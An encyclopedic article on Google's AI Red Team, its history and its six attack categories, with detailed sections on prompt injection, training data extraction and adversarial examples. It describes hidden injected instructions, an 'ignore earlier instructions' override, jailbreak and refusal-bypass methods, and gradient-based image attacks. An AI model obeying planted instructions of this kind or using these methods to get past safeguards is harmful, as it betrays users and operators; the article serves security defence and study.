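# Google's AI Red Team and the Secure AI Framework

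## Red teaming at Google before July 2023

Google's AI Red Team is a group of security specialists who attack the company's own AI systems as an adversary would, so that Google can fix weaknesses before someone else exploits them. Google first wrote about the team publicly on 19 July 2023, when Daniel Fabian, the head of Google Red Teams, announced it in a short post, *Google's AI Red Team* (2023). The same day, Fabian and Jacob Crisp, the company's global head of strategic response, published a longer report, *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (2023). In *The Prompt* (2023), Phil Venables, chief information security officer of Google Cloud, called the report the company's first AI Red Team report and said it was released at the Aspen Security Forum.

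Six weeks earlier, on 8 June, Google had released the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), its guide to securing AI systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) covered the launch that day and named Venables and Royal Hansen, another Google security executive, as the writers of the accompanying post. Fabian and Crisp presented red teaming as one of the capabilities Google uses to support SAIF.

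Nearly all public information about the team comes from people who were working at Google when they provided it. Journalists have interviewed Fabian and watched Google's films, and have mostly repeated what they heard.

### From war games to computer security

The term "red team" came out of the US military during the Cold War. Fabian and Crisp take their history from Micah Zenko, whose 2015 book *Red Team* traces it to the early 1960s. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US armed forces, was developing simulations that drew on game theory, which the Pentagon used to evaluate strategic decisions. Red stood for the Soviet Union and, more loosely, for any adversary. In a typical exercise, a blue team playing the United States defended against a red team playing the Soviets. In *AI red teaming tradecraft*, presented at the hacker convention DEF CON 31 in August 2023,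 Brunner, Fabian and colleagues quoted a military definition in which trained people give an organisation an independent means of challenging its own plans and operations. Independence matters because the people who drew up a plan are badly placed to attack it.

Computer security borrowed the terms "red team" and "blue team". A red team attacks an organisation with its permission. The blue team defends the organisation and must detect and respond to attacks, whether they come from real intruders or the red team. An exercise can therefore show both how far the attackers got and whether anyone noticed and responded correctly.

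Both sides describe attackers' behaviour in terms of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), such as emailing staff a malicious link or moving from one employee's computer to the next to reach a target machine. Defenders can go through a list of TTPs and check whether the company's monitoring would catch each one. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, publishes a well-known list called ATT&CK and has since published one for AI systems.

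Google uses "red teaming" more narrowly than many people who write about AI. Fabian and Crisp reserve it for end-to-end adversarial simulation, in which the team plays an attacker with a specific goal in a specific scenario. They contrast it with adversarial testing, which means trying individual attacks on one part of a system. Brunner and colleagues gave an example of each at DEF CON. Prompting a chatbot to see whether it will produce toxic or biased text is adversarial testing. Red teaming would be playing a crime group that runs a coordinated series of attacks to get past a machine-learning system Google uses to stop abuse. Besides showing how a model responds to particular inputs, the simulated campaign shows whether the system's operators would anticipate it and what the criminals would gain if they did not.

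The distinction also divides the labour. Fabian and Crisp expect the engineers who build an AI product to do their own adversarial testing, and they want red team exercises to supplement it. Brunner and colleagues went through three situations in more detail:

- Where a company only offers machine learning through a programming interface, an ordinary red team may be enough.
- Where it is developing a model, the ordinary red team attacks the infrastructure and the supply chain, AI specialists join the research to anticipate threats, and testers try attacks on the model.
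- Where it builds a model into a product, it needs all of these together.

Fabian and Crisp acknowledge that the vocabulary is still evolving and that other writers use the same words differently. A company that reports having "red teamed" a model may mean only what Google calls adversarial testing.

AI needs its own specialists because machine learning gives attackers extra openings. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, so a flaw is usually in an instruction that a person can find and correct. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. An attacker can tamper with the examples, alter the weights, copy the model, or craft an input that the model handles wrongly. By 2023, researchers had studied such attacks for over a decade, under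 the name adversarial machine learning, and had written hundreds of papers.

Fabian and Crisp caution that much of this research takes place under laboratory conditions and that some of the attacks do not carry over to deployed products. They also warn that an attack that does little harm to a model on its own can become catastrophic when the model is part of a product with access to sensitive data. They give the AI Red Team the job of working out which attacks fall into each group. They consider six kinds of attack the most realistic, including prompt attacks and theft of the model, but expect most attacks on real AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" computer crime.

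### The Google Red Team

The AI Red Team grew out of the Google Red Team, which has attacked the company as a whole since 2010. On 12 January of that year, *A new approach to China* (Drummond, 2010), by Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, reported that the company had detected a sophisticated attack on its corporate infrastructure in mid-December, and that the attack came from China. The intruders had stolen intellectual property from Google, and its investigators found that at least twenty other large companies had been targeted, in industries including finance and chemicals. In an update on 22 March, Google referred to more than twenty other US companies. The investigation also found evidence that outsiders were routinely reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists connected with China, most likely after phishing them or planting malware on their computers.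 Google cited the attacks among its reasons for ending its censorship of search results in mainland China.

The security world knows this intrusion as Operation Aurora, after a word investigators found in the attackers' code. Google told the inside story twelve years later in HACKING GOOGLE, a six-part film series about its security teams, and Android Authority's *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022) retells it. On 14 December 2009, Heather Adkins and other members of the security staff noticed unusual activity that began with a single message to an employee. The message linked to a website that installed malicious software, which gave the attackers a foothold on a Google server. The investigators started in one conference room and eventually occupied the whole building. They pulled hard drives from all over the campus, and they got rid of the intruders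 only after disconnecting every employee from the network and resetting every password. Android Authority, following the film, names the Chinese government as the culprit, which goes further than Google's January 2010 description of an attack "originating from China".

There is little evidence that Google created the Red Team in response to Aurora, although the two came close together. Android Authority says Aurora led to the creation of another unit, the Threat Analysis Group (TAG), which hunts for attackers and studies their methods, but it does not say this of the Red Team.

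Stefan Friedli's 2022 account for Google, *Meet the team responsible for hacking Google*, is the fullest description of how the Red Team began. Friedli joined Google in 2019 after a career in red teaming and penetration testing that included work for Swiss financial institutions, according to the CODE BLUE security conference's programme note on his talk, *Hacking Google*. He writes that the team started in 2010 as a "20% project", Google's name for an initiative that employees pursue outside their everyday duties. Management saw the value of having people with a hacker's outlook look at the company's infrastructure, and the project became a permanent part of the security organisation, with several exercises running at once and members on more than one continent. Friedli does not mention Aurora. The attack may well have made managers more receptive, but the only connection in the public evidence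 is that both events date from the same time.

Within two years Google had extended the idea to privacy, and in August 2012 it advertised for a data privacy engineer to join a "Privacy Red Team". *Google Recruiting Privacy, Security Specialist in Wake of FTC Fines* (Weiss, 2012) linked the vacancy to a $22.5 million fine that the US Federal Trade Commission had imposed in July over the allegation that Google had bypassed the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser. Dark Reading's *Google Red Team To Test Product Privacy* described the move as Google formalising its internal tests of product privacy, and credited the security company Kaspersky Lab with spotting the advertisement. According to Infopackets' *Google's Elite 'Privacy Red Team' Protects Users*, the recruits were to look for privacy risks across all of Google's products, services and business processes and help resolve them.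 The article described the team as probably a response to the company's privacy scandals, but acknowledged that the advertisement did not say so.

Google had a privacy red team eleven years later, though it may not have existed continuously. At DEF CON in 2023, Fabian introduced himself in the slides by Brunner and colleagues as the leader of Google's "Security, Privacy, and ML Red Teams". Google's AI red team was therefore at least the second that the company had dedicated to a single subject.

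David Tomaschik of Google's red team wrote a precise description of its work for colleagues who kept asking the team to "Red Team" products when a different kind of check would have served them better. In 2020 he published it on his blog, System Overlord, so that red teams elsewhere could use it. He defines a red team exercise as a goal-oriented simulation of an attacker targeting part of the company, and distinguishes it from security reviews and penetration tests. In a security review, someone with access to a product's source code and documentation tries to find as many weaknesses in it as possible. A penetration tester lists vulnerabilities and may try to exploit them, but generally without considering what a real attacker would want. A red team, whose scope is the whole organisation, starts from the attacker's goal, tries to use only information the attacker could obtain, and looks only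 for weaknesses that help reach that goal.

In Tomaschik's account of an exercise, the team works with specialists in threat intelligence and incident response to pick data or systems that a real attacker would want and could feasibly reach. It then carries out each stage of an attack as a real attacker would. The team gathers information about the target from the internet (reconnaissance), then gets in through phishing or a weakness in some system. It moves laterally between machines inside the network and finally takes its loot, real or simulated. At every stage it uses only the TTPs that the chosen attacker would have. A nation state might use a zero-day exploit, which relies on a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about, while a petty criminal would send a phishing email. Colleagues who want an exercise must specify the type of attacker and its goal.

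Attackers take the easiest path that does not carry too great a risk of discovery, so the team does too. If it can reach its goal by stealing backups, it may never touch the service that produced the data. The owners of that service then learn that their data was within reach, but almost nothing about whether the service itself is secure. Tomaschik therefore advises them to have a security review first.

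Episode 003 of Google's video series HACKING GOOGLE shows an exercise that matches his description well. The Red Team sets out to get into the project behind Google Glass, the company's smart glasses. According to Android Authority, the team loaded malware onto USB plasma globes, which are small glowing desk ornaments, and offered them to employees around the campus. One employee plugged a globe into a computer. From there the team carried out a series of further infections, which security people call a kill chain, until it had access to the Glass project. The article also mentions the terms of engagement that every member accepts beforehand, which forbid bribery, threats and chloroforming guards. It calls the team's work "penetration and vulnerability tests", but Tomaschik had written two years earlier that the team did not conduct penetration tests, and his account is the better guide because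 he did the work.

Friedli calls the Red Team a sparring partner for the teams that detect and respond to intrusions. He writes that most exercises test detection, so the red team makes it easy for a defender who has spotted something odd to confirm that it belongs to an exercise and go back to watching for real intruders. In other exercises, the defenders must identify the attackers, isolate them and eject them. Safety sometimes limits realism, he adds, because the team, unlike real attackers, must document its actions and obey the law.

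Neither Friedli nor Tomaschik gives any numbers, such as how many exercises the red team ran, how often the blue team caught it, or how many weaknesses Google fixed as a result. Their accounts are good evidence of how the team works, but the only public evidence of how well it works is their word and the fact that Google kept expanding it.

### When the AI Red Team began

Fabian explained why Google wanted a separate team in an interview for Help Net Security's *Google's AI Red Team* (2023). Attacking machine-learning systems takes a deep understanding of the technology, and the existing Red Team had specialised in other things. Hardly anyone can both break into a network and poison a model, so Google paired people who could do one with people who could do the other. Fabian leads both teams. Thomas Brunner, who spoke with him at DEF CON, is one of the machine-learning specialists. Before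 he became an AI red teamer at Google, he had researched attacks on machine-learning systems by outsiders who cannot see inside the model.

Fabian would not discuss real exercises with Help Net Security, but he gave a hypothetical example. In it, the traditional red team compromises an employee with something like the plasma globe and gains access to internal systems, which it had long known how to do. The AI Red Team then uses that access to add a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears.

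The AI Red Team's start date is harder to establish because Google's main publications about the team don't give one. In their July 2023 report, Fabian and Crisp invited readers to meet "Google's dedicated AI Red Team" in episode 003 of *HACKING GOOGLE*. The series came out in October 2022, so by that account the team already existed when the episode was filmed. According to ZDNET's *Hacking AI?*, which appeared soon after the report and drew on an interview Fabian gave to the technology news site The Register, Google created the team "about a year and a half ago". That points to early 2022, which is consistent with the evidence from the series.

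Other evidence fits less well. Friedli does not mention AI in his account of 2022. Android Authority, which had seen the whole film series, describes the Red Team and its attack on Glass but mentions no separate AI team. In 2025 Fabian gave a talk at the RSA Conference, a large security trade event. When Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025) took up the subject that June, the hosts described it as lessons from "two years of AI red teaming at Google". Counting back two years gives the spring of 2023. Fabian's speaker biography for the conference credits him with building both teams, but it doesn't help establish when he did so.

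These statements can be reconciled in two ways, though both are guesses. A few people may have begun attacking AI systems inside the Red Team in 2022 and received a name and a budget later, or the two years may run from when Google began putting generative AI into its products. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) and *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, 2026) both mention the creation of the AI Red Team without giving a year. The team was certainly at work before July 2023, since Fabian and Crisp already drew lessons from its recent exercises, and it probably started in 2022. The phrase "over a decade ago" in the 2026 publications refers to the older Google Red Team, not the AI Red Team.

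The teams' names are a second source of confusion. Fabian's 2023 slides call his AI group the "ML Red Team", for machine learning. They list Mikel Rodriguez as leader of a separate red and blue team, nicknamed "ReBl", at Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory. Indiana University's *Emerging Challenges in Securing Frontier AI Systems* (2024), an article based on a talk Rodriguez gave in autumn 2023, introduces him as leader of "the AI Red Team at Google DeepMind", which is a different group from Fabian's and does different work.

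The two do exchange ideas. In its July 2023 announcement, Google said the AI Red Team draws on DeepMind for research into the latest attacks, the Trust and Safety department for its experience of testing how people abuse content, and the threat intelligence teams Mandiant and TAG for information on what real attackers are doing. In March 2026 Fabian and Rosenblatt gave nearly the same list, with the Google Threat Intelligence Group in place of TAG. TechRadar's *Google warns criminals are building and selling illicit AI tools* reports some of that group's findings, including the PROMPTFLUX malware, which uses Google's Gemini model to find ways to rewrite its own code, probably to escape detection.

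| Group | What it does |
|---|---|
| Google Red Team | Has simulated attackers of many kinds against Google since 2010; Fabian heads it |
| AI Red Team | Simulates attackers who target Google's AI systems; Fabian heads it too |
| Trust and Safety's content red teaming | Tests how people could abuse Google's products through content, and shares what it learns with the AI Red Team |
| Google DeepMind | Google's AI research laboratory; studies new attacks on models and has a red and blue team of its own |
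| Mandiant | Threat intelligence team whose knowledge of real attackers helps the AI Red Team to choose its scenarios |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Tracks attackers and reports on them, including on their use of AI |

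## Attacks through a model's inputs: prompt attacks, training data extraction and adversarial examples

The AI Red Team draws its exercises from a list of six tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) that Fabian and Crisp published in July 2023: prompt attacks, training data extraction, backdooring the model, adversarial examples, data poisoning and exfiltration (theft of the model). Backdoors, poisoning and theft mostly require tampering with a model or copying it. Prompt attacks, extraction and adversarial examples may require no more access than an ordinary customer has, because the attack is contained in what people type, email or upload.

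### How Google chose the six

Fabian and Crisp chose the six attacks they considered most relevant and realistic for real adversaries, based on threat intelligence and more than a decade of building AI systems at Google. In his interview with Venables, Royal Hansen called them techniques that attackers "are likely to use against AI".

They did not publish the threat intelligence. Most of the examples in their report are invented scenarios, and model theft is the only one of the six attacks that they describe as already happening. In March 2026 Fabian and Rosenblatt listed the same six and added that the team refines the list as capabilities, threats and motives change. They also wrote that real-world attacks on AI were still rare, and gave that as a reason for red teaming, because defenders of AI lack the long history of breaches that defenders of ordinary systems can study. The list is therefore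 better read as a forecast by well-placed people than as a record of what criminals do.

Fabian and Crisp refer readers to ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), MITRE's fuller catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's fact sheet (2023) describes ATLAS as a public knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, modelled on ATT&CK and meant for use alongside it. Its entries come from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups, and outsiders can submit cases. ATLAS collects reports from a whole community, unlike Google's list of six attacks, which reflects one company's priorities. It was still catching up with language models when Google's report appeared. In a news release of 6 November 2023, MITRE (2023) announced that it and Microsoft had added techniques and case studies for generative AI.

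At DEF CON, Brunner and colleagues sorted the six attacks under three headings, in slides that the convention's AI Village put online. Backdoors and poisoning come under training data security, prompt injection and adversarial examples under untrusted input, and theft and training data extraction under leaks. But an attacker extracts training data by sending queries, so the technique has as much in common with the input attacks as with theft.

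### Prompt attacks

A large language model extends its input, the prompt, by repeatedly computing which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next and adding one. Developers can therefore program it in ordinary prose, by writing a prompt that describes the task and leaves a gap for the material the model will work on. A user or other outsider who supplies that material can put instructions in it, which may change what the model does. Fabian and Crisp call this a prompt attack.

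In the example "Angler's Luck", a webmail service passes incoming messages to a general-purpose language model and asks it to label each one as phishing or legitimate. A phisher who suspects this adds a paragraph telling the model to choose "legitimate", in white text on a white background so that the victim doesn't see it. The phisher doesn't need to know how the filter works and loses nothing if the trick fails, so it is worth trying even if it seldom works.

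The other example is a grammar checker for schools. The developer's prompt tells the model to act as an English professor and gives six sample sentences, three marked correct and three incorrect, a technique called few-shot prompting. The student's sentence comes last. A student who wants full marks adds a request to disregard the earlier instructions and answer "correct". According to Fabian and Crisp, this works because the model cannot tell which parts of the prompt are instructions and which are the user's input.

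*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains prompt injection using an application that computes F(*p* || *d*), where F is the model, *p* is the developer's prompt, *d* is the outside data, and || means joining two strings end to end. The paper observes that nothing stops an adversary from putting instructions into *d*. F receives a single string, with no separate channel to show where *p* ends.

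Brunner and colleagues compared this to SQL injection, a common way of breaking into websites in the early 2000s. Some sites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a form into a database command, so a visitor could type a command of their own. Programmers solved the problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Operating systems have a similar safeguard. They can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so that data from a stranger never runs as a program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) takes this safeguard as its model. Language models lack an equivalent. Developers can put markers around outside text, label it as data or add a warning, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts these as useful practice, not a hard security boundary. The markers are more tokens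 in the same sequence, and the model weighs them along with everything else.

Whether anyone can build a hard boundary between instructions and data is in dispute. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in current designs. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and it places instructions and data in the same embedding space. The paper argues that, without some separation enforced from outside, no one can guarantee that the model's behaviour depends on what the text means and not on how an adversary has manipulated its representation. The proof covers only designs that lack such separation, and it rules out only perfect prevention. It does not rule out a model that resists 999 injections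 in 1,000, or a product in which the model can be fooled but has no power to do harm.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is less definite, calling the separation of instructions from data an open research question and adding "if attainable". The *Lifecycle* survey lists possible designs: blocks of data that a model cannot treat as commands, attention mechanisms that track where text came from, and policy software outside the model that decides which content may authorise an action. Researchers could also train models to respect labels such as "untrusted document", but a model can learn to read these labels without learning to obey them.

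The usual terms for these attacks depend on who writes the malicious text and what it is for. In a direct prompt injection, the user of the system writes it, as the student does. In an indirect one, somebody else plants it in material that the model will read later while working for an innocent user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), and Fabian and Crisp link to the paper where they name prompt injection among the risks SAIF addresses. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past its maker's restrictions on content, typically by describing a fictional scenario without rules or by pretending to switch on a "developer mode". The user is usually the one attempting it, and is often the only person affected.

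Google considers that last point when deciding what counts as a security flaw. In October 2023 it published rules on which AI flaws it would reward outsiders for reporting (Google, 2023). Prompt injection into a tool qualified if the tool's output is used to make decisions that directly affect victims. Getting a product to generate forbidden or false content in one's own session did not qualify, and Google sent those reports to a different channel. By these rules "Angler's Luck" is a security flaw, because the victim is the person who receives the email.

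Greshake and colleagues had already described delivering injections through emails aimed at automated spam filters. An attacker can also put text on a web page and use search-engine tricks to get it retrieved, or hide an instruction in a snippet that people copy and paste into a chatbot. A short injection can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The researchers tried attacks on code-completion tools, applications they had built, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read the page the user had open, and invisible text on the page was enough to influence its answers. The researchers also described attacks that would steal users' data, steer people to fraudulent sites, or spread like a worm from one email assistant to the next. They gave worked examples but no success rates, so their evidence shows that such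 attacks were possible in early 2023 but not how often they would have worked.

Fabian and Rosenblatt wrote in 2026 that prompt injection poses significantly more risk now that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, take in sensitive data and perform critical actions at the same time. An injection that would make a chatbot give a wrong answer might make an agent unlock the user's front door, to take one of their examples. They also say that many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require an advanced degree in mathematics or computer science, and they compare attacking AI to social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing what they shouldn't.

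Published success rates need careful reading because writers often group jailbreaks and injections together. The *Inseparability* preprint supports its argument about injection with rates of 90–99% on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The attacks it cites split a harmful request over several turns of conversation, which makes them jailbreaks by the definitions above. These rates are evidence that a persistent user can overcome a model's restrictions, but only weak evidence on whether one hidden paragraph in an email would get past a filter. Google DeepMind has measured indirect injection against Gemini directly.

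As a defence, Fabian and Crisp recommend checking and cleaning a model's inputs and outputs, and concede that prompt attacks may require several layers of protection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies a weakness in checking inputs, which is that an input can be formally valid and still carry an adversary's instructions. A program can reject an email because its attachment is malformed, but to reject one because it contains a malicious paragraph, the program has to work out what the paragraph means, which brings back the original problem.

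### Training data extraction

A language model can also reveal text it was trained on. Fabian and Crisp define training data extraction as reconstructing training examples word for word, and warn that these may include passwords or personal details. They expect attackers to prefer models that a company has personalised or trained on personal data.

In their example, a company trains a model on a large collection of emails so that it can finish users' sentences, but doesn't take precautions such as differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can influence the result. An attacker who suspects that a man called John Doe has missed a lot of work lately types a sentence saying so, ends it with "because", and lets the software complete it. If John told friends by email that he was unhappy and looking for other work, the completion might be that he was interviewing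 for a new job.

Google has a model like the one in this scenario, Gmail's autocomplete, which it trained on users' private messages. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) cited it as a case where extraction would break the secrecy of the data. They also noted that such models reportedly use privacy protection during training. Several of the researchers worked at Google, and Fabian and Crisp base their other extraction example on this study.

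The training algorithm adjusts a language model's weights to raise the probability it assigns to each next token in the training text, so a model that had memorised the whole text would get the best possible score. A model can memorise a few passages completely and still perform almost as well on new text as on its training text, because performance is averaged over many passages. In 2020, many people believed that large models did not memorise much, because the average gap was small. For GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Carlini and colleagues attacked, the training loss (a measure of error) was only about 10% lower than the loss on unseen text.

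To find such passages, the researchers generated a great deal of text and then guessed which parts of it came from the training set. The guessing is called membership inference. Its basic tool is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens and f is the probability the model gives each token based on the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. Memorised text should have a low perplexity, but so does predictable text, such as one phrase repeated over and over.

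Carlini and colleagues worked around this by comparing GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text is. One version used the compression library zlib. A phrase repeated fifty times is easy for GPT-2 to predict and also compresses to almost nothing, so the comparison discards it. A long random identifier hardly compresses at all, so if GPT-2 can still predict it easily, it was most likely in the training data.

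They generated three sets of 200,000 samples, ranked each set by six such measures, and picked 100 samples from near the top of each of the 18 rankings. Of those 1,800 candidates, 604 (33.5%) were memorised. In the best of the 18 settings, which prompted GPT-2 with scraps of internet text and ranked the results with zlib, 67% were memorised. The researchers checked their candidates by searching the web, and OpenAI then checked them against the training data. Leaving out people in the news, 46 of the memorised samples named individuals. Another 32 contained contact information, half of them for private individuals and half for businesses. The researchers call the total an extremely loose lower bound because they inspected so few of the samples.

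Fabian and Crisp overstate this study's findings. They write that the researchers extracted the full name, physical address, email address, phone number and fax number of several individuals, although the data was "only mentioned once in the training data". The paper reports all of these details for only one person, and it does not claim that they occurred only once. The researchers counted how many documents contained a string, not how many times it occurred, and a web page can repeat the same string hundreds of times. Each random string they list as occurring in a single document appeared there at least ten times.

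The difference matters because repetition has a large effect on memorisation. The researchers found a document listing web links, each a different number of times, and tested which of them GPT-2 could reproduce. The largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, produced every tested link that occurred 33 times or more and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version produced none without extra help. Larger models memorised more, which was a concern because models about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 already existed.

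In November 2023, four months after Google's report, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that the problem extended to a commercial chatbot. The paper distinguished two kinds of memorisation that earlier work had often conflated. *Discoverable* memorisation is what a model reproduces when the tester gives it the true beginning of a training passage. *Extractable* memorisation is what an attacker can get without having the training data, which is the measure that matters for security. On open models with public training sets, between 0.1% and about 1.4% of generated tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data exactly.

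ChatGPT at first seemed about fifty times safer against training data extraction than any earlier model. Nasr and colleagues then found a kind of prompt that made it stop responding like a chatbot and produce raw internet-style text, which caused it to emit training data 150 times as often as normal. By matching the output against nine terabytes of public web text, they recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200 in query fees. The result was important because it showed that OpenAI's safety training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The flaw was specific to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to deal with it before publishing.

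Google now tests its own models for memorised training data and publishes the results. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, says that a similar attack made the Gemini 2.5 models diverge about 59% of the time, and that roughly 0.2% of the text they then produced counted as memorised. Google found no personal information in the memorised text. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of Google's smaller open models for discoverable memorisation. Google took passages from across the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It found no personal information there either, and reported that any rate of memorised personal information was below what it could detect.

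An outside test of Gemini 2.5 Pro had less reassuring results. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial models, as they report in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. If the model refused, they tried up to 10,000 random variations in the spelling and layout of the instruction until one worked. Once the model had begun reproducing the book, they kept asking it to continue, then measured how much of the book it had reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. Their best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* had the following results.

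| Model | Variations needed to get past refusal | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they adjusted the settings for each one separately. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts yielded 10% or less. They notified all four companies in September 2025 and found in December, when the disclosure period ended, that the method still worked on some of the systems.

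Gemini's 76.8% and Google's 0.2% can both be right. Google's tests estimate how much memorised text turns up on average, whereas Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books they had reason to believe a model would know, and famous books are likely to occur many times in training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) stresses how uneven memorisation is. Duplication raises it, and earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise run from 0.1% to 10%, a range so wide that an average is a poor guide to any particular text. The paper also points out that testers cannot always extract what a model has memorised, so a failed extraction does not prove that the text is absent.

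Newer attacks extract more training data. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports verbatim extraction rates of up to 22.2% on Llama 2 (70B), one of Meta's open-weight models, using an attack that requires no knowledge of the training data. On a later Llama model with safety training, the rate reached 18.8%, compared with 2.8% for an earlier attack.

However, the book results are weak evidence for the risk in Google's John Doe example. Published novels are repeated across the internet and contain no one's private information, so extracting them is mainly a copyright concern. Google's reward rules define extraction as recovering training examples that contain *sensitive* information, which would exclude *Harry Potter*. The danger in the email example comes from rare text, such as a remark one man made to a few friends. Carlini and colleagues' work suggests that a model is far less likely to memorise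 such a remark unless the training data repeats it, although a long email thread in which every reply quotes the last would repeat it many times.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, often so slightly that a person would hardly notice, to make a model get it wrong. Fabian and Crisp mention a photograph that clearly shows a dog but that a model labels a cat, and a speech recording that a program transcribes as a completely different sentence. They say the damage can range from negligible to critical, depending on what the classifier is used for.

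In the red team's example "You're a Celebrity Now", a website invites people to upload photos of celebrities, compares each face with a list, and shows the matches in a gallery. The attacker takes a photo of themselves, adds what looks like faint noise, and appears in the gallery. MITRE's fact sheet mentions losses of more than $77 million from a real adversarial attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system, but it gives no details of the method.

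The attacker in the celebrity example uses the fast gradient sign method, which comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, all then at Google. During training, an algorithm works out how the model's loss would change if it nudged each weight, and moves the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker does the same calculation for the pixels and leaves the weights alone. The change to the image is

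η = ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss. The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate in which the loss changes. The attacker keeps only the direction, plus or minus, and moves each pixel by the same small amount ε. Adding η to the image makes the correct answer less likely. Someone who wants to pass for a particular celebrity needs the targeted version, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) writes as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ loss for target t). The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to *reduce* the loss for the false label.

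According to Goodfellow and colleagues, changes too small to see can reverse a model's decision because the effects of many such changes, all pushing the same way, add up. A very simple face matcher might multiply each pixel's brightness (from 0 to 1) by a weight, add up the results, and report a celebrity if the total is above zero. In this example, the photo has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.5 or −0.5, and the attacker's face scores −10, a clear non-match. The attacker raises each pixel by 0.01 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where the weight is negative. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the total, so 10,000 changes add 50 and raise the score from −10 to +40.

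No pixel has changed by more than 1% of the brightness range. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 0.5 in this example, because its effects mostly cancel out. In general, the attack shifts the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of the change to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels, so an attacker can shift the score further on a larger image. Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make them nearly linear because that makes them easier to train, and that the same arithmetic therefore applies approximately.

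In their best-known picture, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, changed an image classifier's label for a photograph. On images of handwritten digits they used a much larger change of 0.25, which left the digits readable to people, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training the same kind of network on adversarial examples cut that to 17.9%, though its average confidence when wrong was still 81.4%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* notes that the method was designed for speed, not for the smallest possible change. A later refinement takes many small steps instead of one large one and gives better results.

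All of this requires the model's weights, which are needed to compute the gradient. In Fabian and Crisp's celebrity example, the attacker has an open-source copy of the model. In their other example, "Safe Image Uploads", the attacker wants to get forbidden pictures past a social network's filter but has no access to the filter's model. The attacker tests altered pictures on a surrogate, a different model that does a similar job, until one also gets past the real filter. Security researchers call this transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues' account of linear behaviour suggests that it works because networks that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so a change to the input that aligns with one network's weights will roughly align with another's. In their digit experiments, adversarial examples made for one network produced error rates of 19.6% and 40.9% on a differently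 trained one, depending on which of the two was the surrogate.

Transfer has become a way to attack the largest commercial models, which take images as well as text and whose weights are secret. The usual test alters a source picture so that the model mistakes it for a chosen target picture. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) describes a newer method and tests it on Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with 1,000 pairs of pictures for each model. The average success rate was 66.7%, 21.5 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier method. The gains were much larger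 on the GPT-5.6 models than on Claude and Gemini.

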